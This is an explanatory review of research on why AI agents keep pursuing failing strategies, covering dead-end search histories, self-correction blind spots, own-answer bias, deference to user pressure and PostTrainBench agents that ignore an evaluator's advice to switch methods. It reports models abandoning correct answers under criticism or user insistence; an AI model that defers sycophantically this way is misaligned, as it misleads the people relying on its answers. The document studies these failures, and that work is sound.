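A search agent's context fills up with its own queries and their results, and a record of failed searches might keep it searching in the same place. To test this, Xiao and Yu wrote a history of ten searches along a dead end, gave it to agents, and measured how often the agents then tried another line of inquiry.

### Two trails from one question

For this experiment, a program generated 200 small worlds by filling sentence templates with invented names, dates and relationships, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Each world is a collection of 19 to 29 documents, most of them a sentence or two long. In one world, the question is "Which organization was founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials?" Answering it takes four documents:

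1. The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory's delegation.
2. Dagny Hollman led that delegation and was the curator.
3. In 1951, Hollman left Halcyon and set up a new organisation in Harrowgate.
4. Cobalt Laboratories was established in Harrowgate in 1951, with Hollman as its founding director.

A second trail leads from the event's organising committee through someone called Ilsa Kalvane to Meridian Analytics, but it never connects to the curator.

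The agent has two tools. One searches by keyword and returns up to three documents, each with a title and a short snippet, and the other opens a document in full. The agent can make 12 calls before it has to answer. Its context already contains ten searches along the second trail, written as its own tool calls and followed by the results the search tool gives for those queries. These searches don't count toward the 12 calls. The user message that follows is "Continue your investigation from where you left off, then answer the question." The agent gets no error message when the trail fails to lead anywhere, so it has to notice that it isn't getting closer to the curator.

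An agent counts as having switched if at least one of its new searches returns a page where most documents belong to the productive trail.

### Separating length from content

A history of ten searches also makes the context longer. To separate the two effects, Xiao and Yu wrote a neutral history with the same number of searches and results, and within 5% of the same length. It looks up documents from the same world that have nothing to do with either trail. If $p_0$, $p_N$ and $p_D$ are the switch rates with no history, the neutral history and the dead-end history, then

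$$p_0 - p_D = \underbrace{(p_0 - p_N)}_{\text{any history of that length}} + \underbrace{(p_N - p_D)}_{\text{dead-end content}}.$$

Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba, switched in 100% of worlds with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. Of the total drop of 76.5 points, 13 are therefore due to the history's length and 63.5 to its content.

| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead-end history | Fall due to content (points) |
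|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

All nine models switched every time when they had no history. A tenth, Claude Fable 5, couldn't take part because its safety layer blocks invented tool histories. The effect of content is statistically reliable in eight models but large in only one. The other eight of the nine still switched in more than four worlds out of five. Two dead-end steps were enough to make Qwen3-Next switch much less often.

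The zeros for length are weaker evidence than they look, because one productive page in up to 12 calls is enough to count as a switch. Suppose an agent makes eight searches, and each has an independent chance $q$ of landing on the productive trail. Its switch rate is then

$$1-(1-q)^8,$$

which is 99.6% at $q = 0.5$ and still 90% at $q = 0.25$. A history could therefore halve the agent's chance of making a productive search and lower its switch rate by less than ten points. An agent that spent most of its budget on the dead end before leaving it would also count as having switched.

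### What counts as leaving the trail

The Norwick example shows a problem with the neutral comparison. The first search in the dead-end history is for the organising committee, and it returns three documents, about the committee, the Halcyon delegation and the Norwick Trials. Judging by their titles, the last two belong to the productive trail. This search would have counted as a switch if an agent had made it during its own turn, even though it is the first step of the dead end.

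Agents with no history therefore had little chance of failing, since almost any search that named the event should return a similar page, and they had no earlier search to switch from. After the neutral history, the agent still hadn't looked up the event, so its first sensible search was likely to count. After the dead-end history, it had already seen this page and had less reason to search for it again. Some of the 63.5 points may therefore come from the agent having already tried the obvious query, rather than from reluctance to leave the dead end. A fairer control would begin with the same search for the committee and then move on to neutral documents.

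The measure also doesn't distinguish between continuing a failing search and stopping. An agent that immediately answers "Meridian Analytics" makes no searches, so it counts as not having switched, just like an agent that uses all 12 calls on Ilsa Kalvane. Both would get the question wrong.

The agent is also told to continue from where it left off, which an obedient agent could take as a request to keep following the same lead. Xiao and Yu print this instruction only for the dead-end history, and describe the neutral history as matching its shape exactly. Even if both histories end with the instruction, it would mean something different in each. After the dead-end history, continuing means finding out more about Kalvane, but after ten irrelevant lookups there is no lead to follow. Removing the instruction from both versions would show how much of the effect is due to obedience.

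### Whose search it was

A separate test kept the ten dead-end steps but changed who had supposedly taken them. Both versions listed the steps in the user's message, one per line. One version described them as the agent's own work so far, and the other as notes from a previous assistant.

None of the ten models showed a detectable difference in how often they switched when the work was someone else's rather than their own. Eight met the study's standard for equivalence, which was a difference within 5 points either way. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when the work was someone else's, but this could be chance.

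Own-answer bias and a sunk-cost effect based on personal responsibility both predict that an agent will abandon a trail more readily when someone else followed it. That didn't happen. A broader sunk-cost effect could still explain the result, because people also respond to other people's investments. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* reports this in eight experiments with 6,076 participants, and the effect didn't depend on how close the participants were to the person who had invested. A model that had picked up this tendency would persist equally with its own searches and a stranger's. But two searches seem too small an investment to change Qwen3-Next's behaviour so much.

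Length and ownership both look like weak explanations for why Qwen3-Next continues a failed search, so the best remaining explanation is the content of the searches. The failed searches contain names to look up and queries to imitate, and they are close enough to the question to seem worth continuing.

The ownership test may have been unable to detect an effect in some models. For Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was exactly zero, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. The study reports the same margin for comparisons in which models switched in every world under both conditions, so these three models probably switched nearly every time, whoever the notes were attributed to.

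If so, the format of the history matters more than its supposed author. Opus 5 switched in 85% of worlds when the ten steps appeared as its own tool calls, but would have switched in nearly all of them if the same steps had appeared as notes. A stronger ownership test would keep the tool-call format and change only the author. It would also need a harder measure of switching, so that the models couldn't all score close to 100%.

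### Invented histories and self-made ones

The agents in the main experiment hadn't done any of the work in their histories. They may not have noticed. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), models asked to continue a conversation almost never remarked on replaced turns. But a model can respond differently to text it didn't write without saying so. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), chat-trained models were more certain of their next words when they continued their own text than when they continued another model's. An agent might therefore be more committed to a line of search it had chosen itself, in which case an experiment that uses invented histories would understate its persistence.

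Xiao and Yu also ran a version with no invented history. They rigged the agent's first five searches so that the results favoured the dead end, and let the search tool work normally from the sixth search on. Only 12.5% of Qwen3-Next's runs reached a sixth search, compared with 99.5% of Opus 5's. Among runs that reached it, nine of the ten models switched away from the dead end 78% to 99% of the time, while Haiku 4.5 did so 49% of the time.

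Qwen3-Next reached a sixth search in 25 of its 200 runs and switched in 24 of them. After the invented history, it had switched in fewer than a quarter of worlds. This difference doesn't show that it is flexible about its own work, because the runs that lasted longest may have been the ones in which it was most likely to explore. Its usual problem was ending the search too early to have a fair chance of finding the other trail, either by answering or by using its calls to open documents.

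### Long searches on harder questions

Agents on realistic search tasks keep going for a long time when they are failing. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied six open-weight agents on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 difficult questions about a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked which documents contain relevant evidence. Failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, and 78% to 94% of all search steps added no new evidence.

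These agents rarely repeated themselves. Between 44% and 70% of their searches shared little wording with the previous one, and at most 5% were near-copies of it. Liu and colleagues describe the long failed runs as "rational continuation". The agent keeps looking because it doesn't have the answer yet, but its queries can't find the evidence. That is a fair reason to keep searching, but a weaker one for using the same approach.

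New wording doesn't guarantee a new strategy either. One question required an agent to identify an article's author from a chain of clues. Kimi K2.6 spent 90 turns on it and made 54 searches that counted as new angles, but many of these were guesses about the final answer, and it never found the author. GLM 5.1 worked through the clues and finished in 19 turns. On another question, GLM 5.1 misread a clue, settled on Uttarakhand in India when the answer concerned Idaho, and explained away every clue that didn't fit. Kimi K2.6 answered that question correctly by checking American states one by one.

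Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, measured both habits on the related BrowseComp benchmark. Runs that investigated specific candidates but seldom changed direction succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 26% for runs that often changed direction without specific candidates. The most successful runs did both, though this may be partly because both are easier to do on easier questions.

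The proposed remedy is to have the agent list up to five hypotheses, explore each in a separate branch and compare the evidence before committing to one. This raised Qwen3.5-122B's score on a small version of the benchmark from 46.7 to 60.0. But five ordinary runs followed by a majority vote scored 56.7, so extra attempts could account for most of the gain. The branches used about 29% fewer tool calls than the five full runs.

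### Failing to find, open or use contrary evidence

An agent can also start down the wrong trail because a user suggests it. In another part of Xiao and Yu's study, a user names the wrong answer, says they aren't sure and asks the agent to check. The collection contains three documents for the wrong answer and three for the right one, and the agent has eight calls. By comparing these runs with runs without the suggestion, the researchers could see where the contrary evidence was lost:

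- **Finding it.** Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because their searches returned contrary documents much less often. Luna put the suggested name in 79% of its queries, up from 14%. A keyword search naturally returns documents that contain that name, so the search tool contributed to the problem.
- **Opening it.** Contrary documents appeared in Qwen3-Next's results only 9.5 points less often, but it opened them 32.5 points less often. Its accuracy fell by 34 points.
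- **Using it.** Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 opened contrary documents about as often as before and MiniMax M2.5 only slightly less often, yet their accuracy fell by 15 to 22 points.

Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The other models' losses may come from deference to the user rather than attachment to a hypothesis. When the agents instead stated their own first guess before searching, accuracy changed detectably only in GLM-5, where it improved.

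Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 30 points for Luna and 40 for Sol. GLM-5 also gained 30 points, although it opened hardly any more contrary documents. MiniMax M2.5 did open more of them but became 10.5 points less accurate, so seeing contrary evidence doesn't always improve accuracy.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a related habit in models playing a game where they had to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. The models often tested sets that fitted their current guess, when sets that broke it would have been more informative. For models that reason before answering, two prompts that encouraged them to consider the opposite raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. When models answered without reasoning, one prompt raised the average from about 19% to 25% and the other lowered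 it to 13%.

Estimates differ on how often search agents fail because they never find the evidence. Liu and colleagues put the share at 52% to 64% of errors for five of their six agents, while *SearchAuditor* (2026) attributes only 22.8% of failures to this cause. The studies tested different agents, and Liu and colleagues count every wrong answer for which the agent never retrieved a document with sufficient evidence, whereas *SearchAuditor* tries to identify what caused the failure. In *SearchAuditor*, the share of failures caused by not finding the evidence falls from about 30% among the agents that search least to 16% to 19% among those that search most. More than half of the failures in the latter group came from mishandling candidate answers or neglecting part of the question.

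## Correcting one's own answer and correcting someone else's

A search agent may stick with a wrong answer because it lacks evidence against it or because the answer is its own. Single questions work well for separating these explanations, because researchers can show a model the same wrong answer either as its own work or as someone else's.

Early research on self-correction found that models changed their answers too readily. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, without telling them whether the first answer was right. The table shows accuracy before and after two rounds of review.

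| Model | School maths, first answer | After review | Common-sense questions, first answer | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

When GPT-3.5 changed a maths answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. On the common-sense questions, the wrong options often looked relevant, and asking the model to review its answer may have pushed it toward one of them.

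Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $f$ the chance that a review fixes a wrong answer, and $s$ the chance that it spoils a right one. The review changes accuracy by

$$(1-a)\,f - a\,s,$$

so it helps only if $f/s$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. For GPT-4 on school maths, a review would have to be more than 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but they used the answer key to stop the process once the model was right, which makes $s$ zero. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing would have raised it almost as much, to 87.9%, because each question has five options and two guesses among the four untried ones would fix half of the wrong answers.

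### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct errors that they are able to correct. In one version of the test, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, the user only asks the question. The wrong answer is already written at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot*:

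$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

A model that corrects its own errors and the user's equally well scores zero, and one that corrects only the user's errors scores 100%. Fourteen open models without reasoning averaged 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4%. The table gives the open models' average accuracy on three sets of questions.

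| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, such as 1 + 1 | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School maths with a planted mistake | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder maths with a real model's mistake | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word gives no information about what is wrong, so the models must already have been able to make many of these corrections.

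Tsui's explanation is that the training data for ordinary assistants rarely contains corrections. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in collections of training examples. In five collections for ordinary assistants, the typical example had none, perhaps because people prefer answers without false starts. In two large collections produced by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

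Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. On school maths, its accuracy rose from 2% to 36% when the error was in its own reply. But its accuracy fell from 65% to 56% when the error was the user's, which also makes the blind spot smaller.

The two versions of the test differ in more than who made the error. When the error is in a user's message, the model is expected to reply, but when it is in the model's own reply, that reply may already be finished. In one of Tsui's examples, the model's reply begins "The answer is 3", and the model ends its turn there. Adding "Wait" makes it much harder for the model to stop at that point. Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate the effects of the speaker's role and the text's position, and therefore makes no claim about authorship itself.

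The model does seem to process an error differently when it appears in its own reply. Using a method similar to Karvonen's for chess skill, Tsui averaged the difference in Llama-3.1-8B's activations between the two versions and subtracted it while the model processed an error in its own reply. Accuracy on school maths rose from 2% to 26%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The word "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it probably works in another way.

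Another limitation is that all the planted answers are wrong, so anything that makes a model change its answer looks helpful. About half of the trivial questions ask which of two items is larger or smaller, so a model can get them right just by switching to the other item. In normal use, adding "Wait" to every answer could also turn right answers into wrong ones, as the reviews did in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

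The effect was also much smaller for errors that models had actually made. When Tsui presented three small models with their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest. Some of the errors they did fix might have disappeared if the models had tried again.

### Models trained to reason

Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models. After errors in its own reply, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% accuracy with reasoning turned off and 89.4% with it on. Adding "Wait" while reasoning was off raised accuracy to 79.3%.

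This training may strengthen an ability that models already have. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of open models and found that the models often corrected these errors, even without training in long reasoning. This seems more encouraging than Tsui's result, possibly because a model still working through a problem has more opportunity to notice a mistake than one whose reply already contains an answer.

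Reasoning models can also settle on an answer too early. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai et al., 2026) reports that this problem grows with model size and task difficulty. *AhaPro* (2026) points out that even a model that notices a problem may fail to find a better hypothesis, or may find one and not adopt it. Its experiments try to separate these failures by varying whether the earlier reasoning is kept and whether an independent search for alternatives is added.

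### Showing or hiding the first answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model treats an answer differently because it is its own, without planting an error. A model first chooses which of two latitudes is right for a city. It then receives a message that describes advice from another model and states that model's accuracy. The advice supports the first answer, opposes it or is blank, and the first model then gives a final answer. The advising model didn't exist, so the researchers could choose its advice.

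The researchers either left the model's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". People can't forget their first answer on request, so this comparison would be impossible with them. The researchers measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options.

On average across all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed 13.1% of its answers when they were visible to it and 32.5% when they were hidden. Showing the model its answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 21 percentage points.

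The switching rates alone don't prove that the model was biased toward its first answer, because a model that can't see that answer is answering the question afresh, and some changes are random. The confidence results are stronger evidence. Without advice, Gemma was about as confident as an ideal reasoner when its answer was hidden, but 21 points too confident when its answer was visible, even though it had received no new information.

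Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma was just copying the earlier answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of the wrong answers and 8.8% of the right ones, so its answers still depended on the question. Models might copy more when they are less confident.

The bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. This is good evidence for own-answer bias, but the researchers also told Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have led it to give that model's answer less weight.

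Newer models show a similar effect on confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that six open models gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than identical answers from a user. The models' confidence was more accurate when their answers were presented as the user's.

### Too stubborn and too easily persuaded

Gemma also gave too much weight to opposing advice. Suppose it has confidence $p$ in its first answer, and an adviser with accuracy $r$ recommends the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the first answer is right become

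$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

These odds favour switching only when $p$ is lower than $r$. The table compares this rule with Gemma's behaviour when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches below this confidence | Gemma usually switched below this confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma abandoned many answers that were probably right by its own estimate when an adviser disagreed, even though the adviser was right only 50% of the time, no better than chance on a two-option question. On average, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice had about the right effect.

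These results make "sycophancy" a misleading word for own-answer bias. The word normally means agreeing too readily with someone else, especially a user. A model that was only sycophantic should also overreact to supporting advice, and seeing its own answer shouldn't make it less likely to change it. Gemma seems to have two opposing biases, one toward its own answer when that answer is visible and one toward criticism.

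Their relative strength depends on the model:

| Model | Switched after opposing advice, own answer hidden | Own answer visible | Change in confidence compared with ideal, own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.6 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.4 times |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.4 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not measured |

Without advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and only 0.7% when it could see them. With advice, it gave up most of its answers even when it could see them, so a test that measured only this switching would suggest it had almost no tendency to keep its answers.

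The result for o1-preview shows that reasoning doesn't always remove own-answer bias. Tsui's reasoning models could check a sum by redoing it, but a model that doesn't remember a city's latitude can't work it out from the question. Reasoning may help mainly when it gives the model an independent way to check its answer.

### What changes when an argument is the model's own

A model can also abandon its current answer after reading its own argument for a different one. After a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, gave it an argument for a wrong option. With reasoning off, the seven models changed their answers in 17.5% to 97.3% of cases, and GPT-5.1 did so in 23.4%.

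When the researchers told each model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session, switching rose by an average of 7.1 points, and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. Giving extra weight to anything labelled as one's own work can explain this increase, but attachment to the current answer can't. Some of that weight may be reasonable, since a model told that it previously argued for a different answer to the same question has some reason to doubt its current one. The researchers didn't tell the models that the argument came from an instruction to defend the wrong option.

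This effect may be fading. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a planted opinion about a moral dilemma influenced models most when presented as their own past judgment, less when presented as the user's, and least when presented as another AI's. These differences were much smaller in the five newer models.

Models may not resist good corrections to their own work, either. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four mid-tier models write drafts that failed to follow a simple instruction, such as to use only capital letters. A program checked that a proposed edit fixed the problem. The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of these edits, while other models reading the same drafts rejected 20.4%.

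The study compared only 85 drafts, so it could have missed an effect of up to about 13 points. The outside models also varied a lot in how strict they were. The result is compatible with Tsui's, because accepting a specific correction is easier than finding an error without being asked to look for one. In Xiao and Yu's search experiment, too, agents left a dead end about as often whether the notes were presented as their own or someone else's.

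### User pressure that outlasts a reset

A model may also keep a wrong answer because a user has pushed for it. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested this with seven open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A scripted user insisted more and more strongly on a wrong answer, then asked the model to ignore that pressure and answer from factual knowledge, with the earlier conversation still in context.

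The table shows the average probability of the wrong answer for some of the models. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro contains difficult questions on many subjects.

| Model and questions | No pressure | Under pressure | After the reset request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 10% | 93% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 8% | 97% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 8% | 96% | 36% |
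| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 9% | 92% | 75% |

Across all 14 combinations of model and question set, the wrong answer was still 30 points more likely after the reset request than without any pressure. Mentioning a wrong answer had a smaller effect of 5 to 17 points in several control conversations, and a neutral conversation had almost no effect.

By a strict standard, the reset request restored normal behaviour in 2 of the 14 combinations. Having the user admit the mistake also worked in 2, and asking the model to check its answer worked in 3. Removing the conversation worked in all 14, as expected, because the model then sees almost the same text as it did without pressure.

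Deference to a user means adopting a position because the user holds it, so unlike own-answer bias, it should end when the user admits being wrong. But the conversation also contains the model's earlier replies, which often repeat the wrong answer. A model could therefore adopt the wrong answer out of deference and then keep it because it has already stated it.

Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these causes. One test would keep the user's insistence but replace the model's replies with neutral acknowledgements. If the wrong answer stayed just as likely after the reset request, the model's tendency to stick to its own replies couldn't be the cause. Another test would keep the wrong replies and remove the user's insistence.

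The difference matters for agents because they often work for long periods without a user. Deference could make an agent start with a user's bad suggestion, but it can't explain why an agent keeps a strategy it chose itself, without a user's recommendation.

### From single questions to repeated losses

These experiments differ from the situation of an agent with a losing strategy. The models only had to choose or correct an answer and lost nothing by changing it, whereas an agent that changes strategy may have to discard useful work.

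Kumaran and colleagues' models received advice, whereas an agent sees a lost game or a failed test. In the planet game, DeepSeek-V3.2 almost never switched after a loss, though models should switch too readily if they treat losses as they treat criticism. Researchers could test whether the form of the evidence matters by giving one model the same bad result either as a score or as a colleague's criticism.

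Tsui's 64.5% is also a poor estimate of how often agents miss their own mistakes, because the experiment doesn't test the combination of conditions that agents face. An agent's earlier action is in its own turn, as in the version where models did badly, but the agent then receives a result and starts a new turn, as in the version where they did well.

A single boost to confidence also seems too small to explain long runs of failure. Suppose an agent is 70% confident that its strategy is the better of two, and each loss halves the odds that it is. The agent should switch after two losses. If own-answer bias first raises its confidence by 21 points to 91%, it should switch after four. The bias delays the switch by only two losses, and overreacting to losses would shorten that delay.

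An agent's bias toward its own answer could last longer if the agent grew more confident each time it repeated its choice. The single-question experiments don't test this, and in a long record the effect would be hard to distinguish from copying.

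## Research agents that refine a failing plan

An agent that trains another model can reconsider its method before each training run, and the resulting score measures how well the method worked. Lim and colleagues analysed 1,338 sessions from PostTrainBench, a benchmark that gives an agent ten hours and one GPU to improve a small base model's score on a test. The sessions covered seven tests, four base models and three harnesses (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and OpenCode).

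Lim and colleagues count a strategy switch only when the agent changes its training algorithm, data source or sequence of training stages. They treat everything else as execution. The main algorithms are *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own answers and is trained to favour those that score well.

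Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest score that strategy $s$ could reach with the best possible execution, and $V^*$ the highest score that any strategy could reach. If an agent keeps its first strategy $s_1$ for the whole session and its best score is $V(\tau)$, its shortfall has two parts:

$$\underbrace{V^* - V(\tau)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{V^* - V^*(s_1)}_{\text{strategy}} + \underbrace{V^*(s_1) - V(\tau)}_{\text{execution}}.$$

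Suppose supervised fine-tuning could reach 60 points on some test and reinforcement learning could reach 75. An agent that uses only supervised fine-tuning scores 52. Of the 23 points it falls short, 15 come from its choice of strategy and 8 from execution, so better fine-tuning could recover at most 8. In practice nobody knows the best possible scores, so the formula defines the two shortfalls but doesn't measure them.

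### How often agents changed strategy

Agents started at least one training run in 900 of the 1,338 sessions. They started none in the other 438, which is a lot given that Lim and colleagues call them reliable executors. Agents changed strategy in 74 of the 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, or 2.1%. They changed the data source in 38 of these pairs, the algorithm in 35 and the training stages in one. The 35 algorithm changes came from just 16 sessions, and 15 of the changes were returns to supervised fine-tuning.

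The true rate is probably a little higher, because Lim and colleagues could identify the data source on both sides of only 1,401 pairs. The 38 changes are 2.7% of those. If agents changed their data equally often in the remaining pairs, the overall rate would also be 2.7%, which is still low.

The first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Where the initial plan was clear, Claude Code started by fine-tuning all of the model's weights in 72% of sessions. In 90%, Codex CLI started with a method that uses less compute, typically by training only a small set of added weights. The difference was in the same direction in all 28 combinations of test and base model. The harness may matter as well as the model, since GLM-5.2, which is not an Anthropic model, used only full fine-tuning in six extra sessions in Claude Code.

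Staying with a default isn't always a mistake. The table compares a test of calling software functions with AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems.

| Harness | Function calling, average score | Strategy switches | AIME, average score | Strategy switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.86 | 0 of 171 | 0.05 | 14 of 132 |
| Codex CLI | 0.57 | 0 of 67 | 0.01 | 3 of 120 |
| OpenCode | 0.37 | 0 of 195 | 0.02 | 1 of 196 |

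Claude Code had little reason to abandon a method that scored 0.86. On AIME, where its method scored near zero, it switched methods after about one training run in nine. The other two harnesses rarely switched, although their scores were even closer to zero.

The few agents that changed algorithms had mixed results. One raised its win rate on a writing test from about 8% to 16.7%, while another's score on a stand-in for the same test fell from 0.539 to 0.478.

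### Better records, advice and more computation

To find out what was missing, Lim and colleagues ran controlled sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The agent trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for AIME, GSM8K (school maths) or HumanEval (short programming problems). Each session lasted ten hours on four GPUs, and the researchers ran each setup three times per test.

The researchers first gave the agent more experience to draw on, through a journal for plans and results, a library of skills distilled from the documentation of training software, and an evaluator that examined the models it trained and suggested next steps. The average score over the three tests rose from 33 to 49. The evaluator helped most, and without it the average fell to 38.

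Lim and colleagues then compared the evaluator's suggestions with what the agent did in one session per test. The agent adopted all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On HumanEval, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of its 14 reports, and the journal recorded that supervised fine-tuning had levelled off at 102 or 103 of 164 problems. The agent wrote scripts for reinforcement learning but never ran them. It trained 14 variants of supervised fine-tuning instead.

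The evaluator that recommended the switch was also Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain why the agent kept declining it. The two copies had different roles and contexts, and the evaluator's job was easier because it could recommend a new training stage without using any of its own remaining hours on it.

The figure of 21 refusals overstates how many different suggestions the agent refused, because a suggestion counts again each time the evaluator repeats it. All 11 refusals on HumanEval were of reinforcement learning, and all three on AIME were of a warm-up stage of supervised fine-tuning, so 14 of the 21 concern only two ideas. The agent may have been right to decline the warm-up, since in another experiment it found that the same base model could already produce the required format without one.

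The evidence on computation is weaker. Agents with the journal, skills and evaluator used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as agents without them. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the tokens, and the last 11 million added only 2.1 points. On AIME, 14 million extra tokens yielded one more solved problem. These results show that long sessions have diminishing returns. But Lim and colleagues measured token use without controlling it, so we can't tell whether more reasoning at the right moment would lead an agent to switch plans.

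### Human instructions before and during a session

In the next test, a human reviewed the agent's plan before training began. For AIME, the agent proposed supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 to 30,000 examples. The reviewer told it to use that only as a brief warm-up and to spend most of the session on reinforcement learning. The agent agreed, then found the warm-up unnecessary and skipped it. It could therefore carry out, and even simplify, a strategy it hadn't proposed.

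It then got stuck on the new strategy. Its best scores came within the first few training runs, and later runs mostly scored zero. It kept adjusting the learning rate and one other setting, retried what its journal listed as failures, and never restored its best model.

Lim and colleagues also took one completed session per test, went back to a point partway through, and ordered the agent to switch to a named strategy that included reinforcement learning. In a third branch from the same point, they asked the agent to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative. All branches had the same amount of time remaining.

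| From the branch point | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's original continuation | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Request to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Order to switch | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

The instruction to switch raised scores by 17.44 points on GSM8K and 10.8 on HumanEval. The gain on AIME is too small to interpret, especially because a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts was right.

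Each time it was asked to reconsider, the agent reaffirmed supervised fine-tuning and went back to adjusting data and settings. In the AIME branch, it moved from full fine-tuning to the method that needs less compute, which is a strategy switch by the study's definition, but it did so because an unfinished training run was taking up the GPUs.

### A missing decision or missing knowledge

Lim and colleagues conclude that the agent keeps its strategy because it does not decide to reopen it, and their tests support this. The agent kept its strategy when the evaluator named an alternative without ordering it to switch, and also when it was asked to reconsider without being given an alternative. It switched when ordered to adopt a named alternative, much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched in Ye's experiment when given a standing instruction about failed tools.

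But the order also gave the agent knowledge. Lim and colleagues chose the branch points and alternatives after the sessions had finished, so they knew that the original approach would stall. Ordering the agent to change strategy but letting it choose the new one would separate the effect of deciding to switch from the quality of the human's choice. If the agent then chose badly, a lack of knowledge would be part of the problem after all.

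The size of the gains is also misleading. The three sessions used for branching had the journal, skills and evaluator. Other sessions with the same help and no human guidance averaged 77.3% on GSM8K, so Lim and colleagues happened to branch from an unusually poor session. The order to switch raised its score, but only to 12 points below that average. On HumanEval, the branch that switched scored 62.8%, exactly the average for sessions without human guidance.

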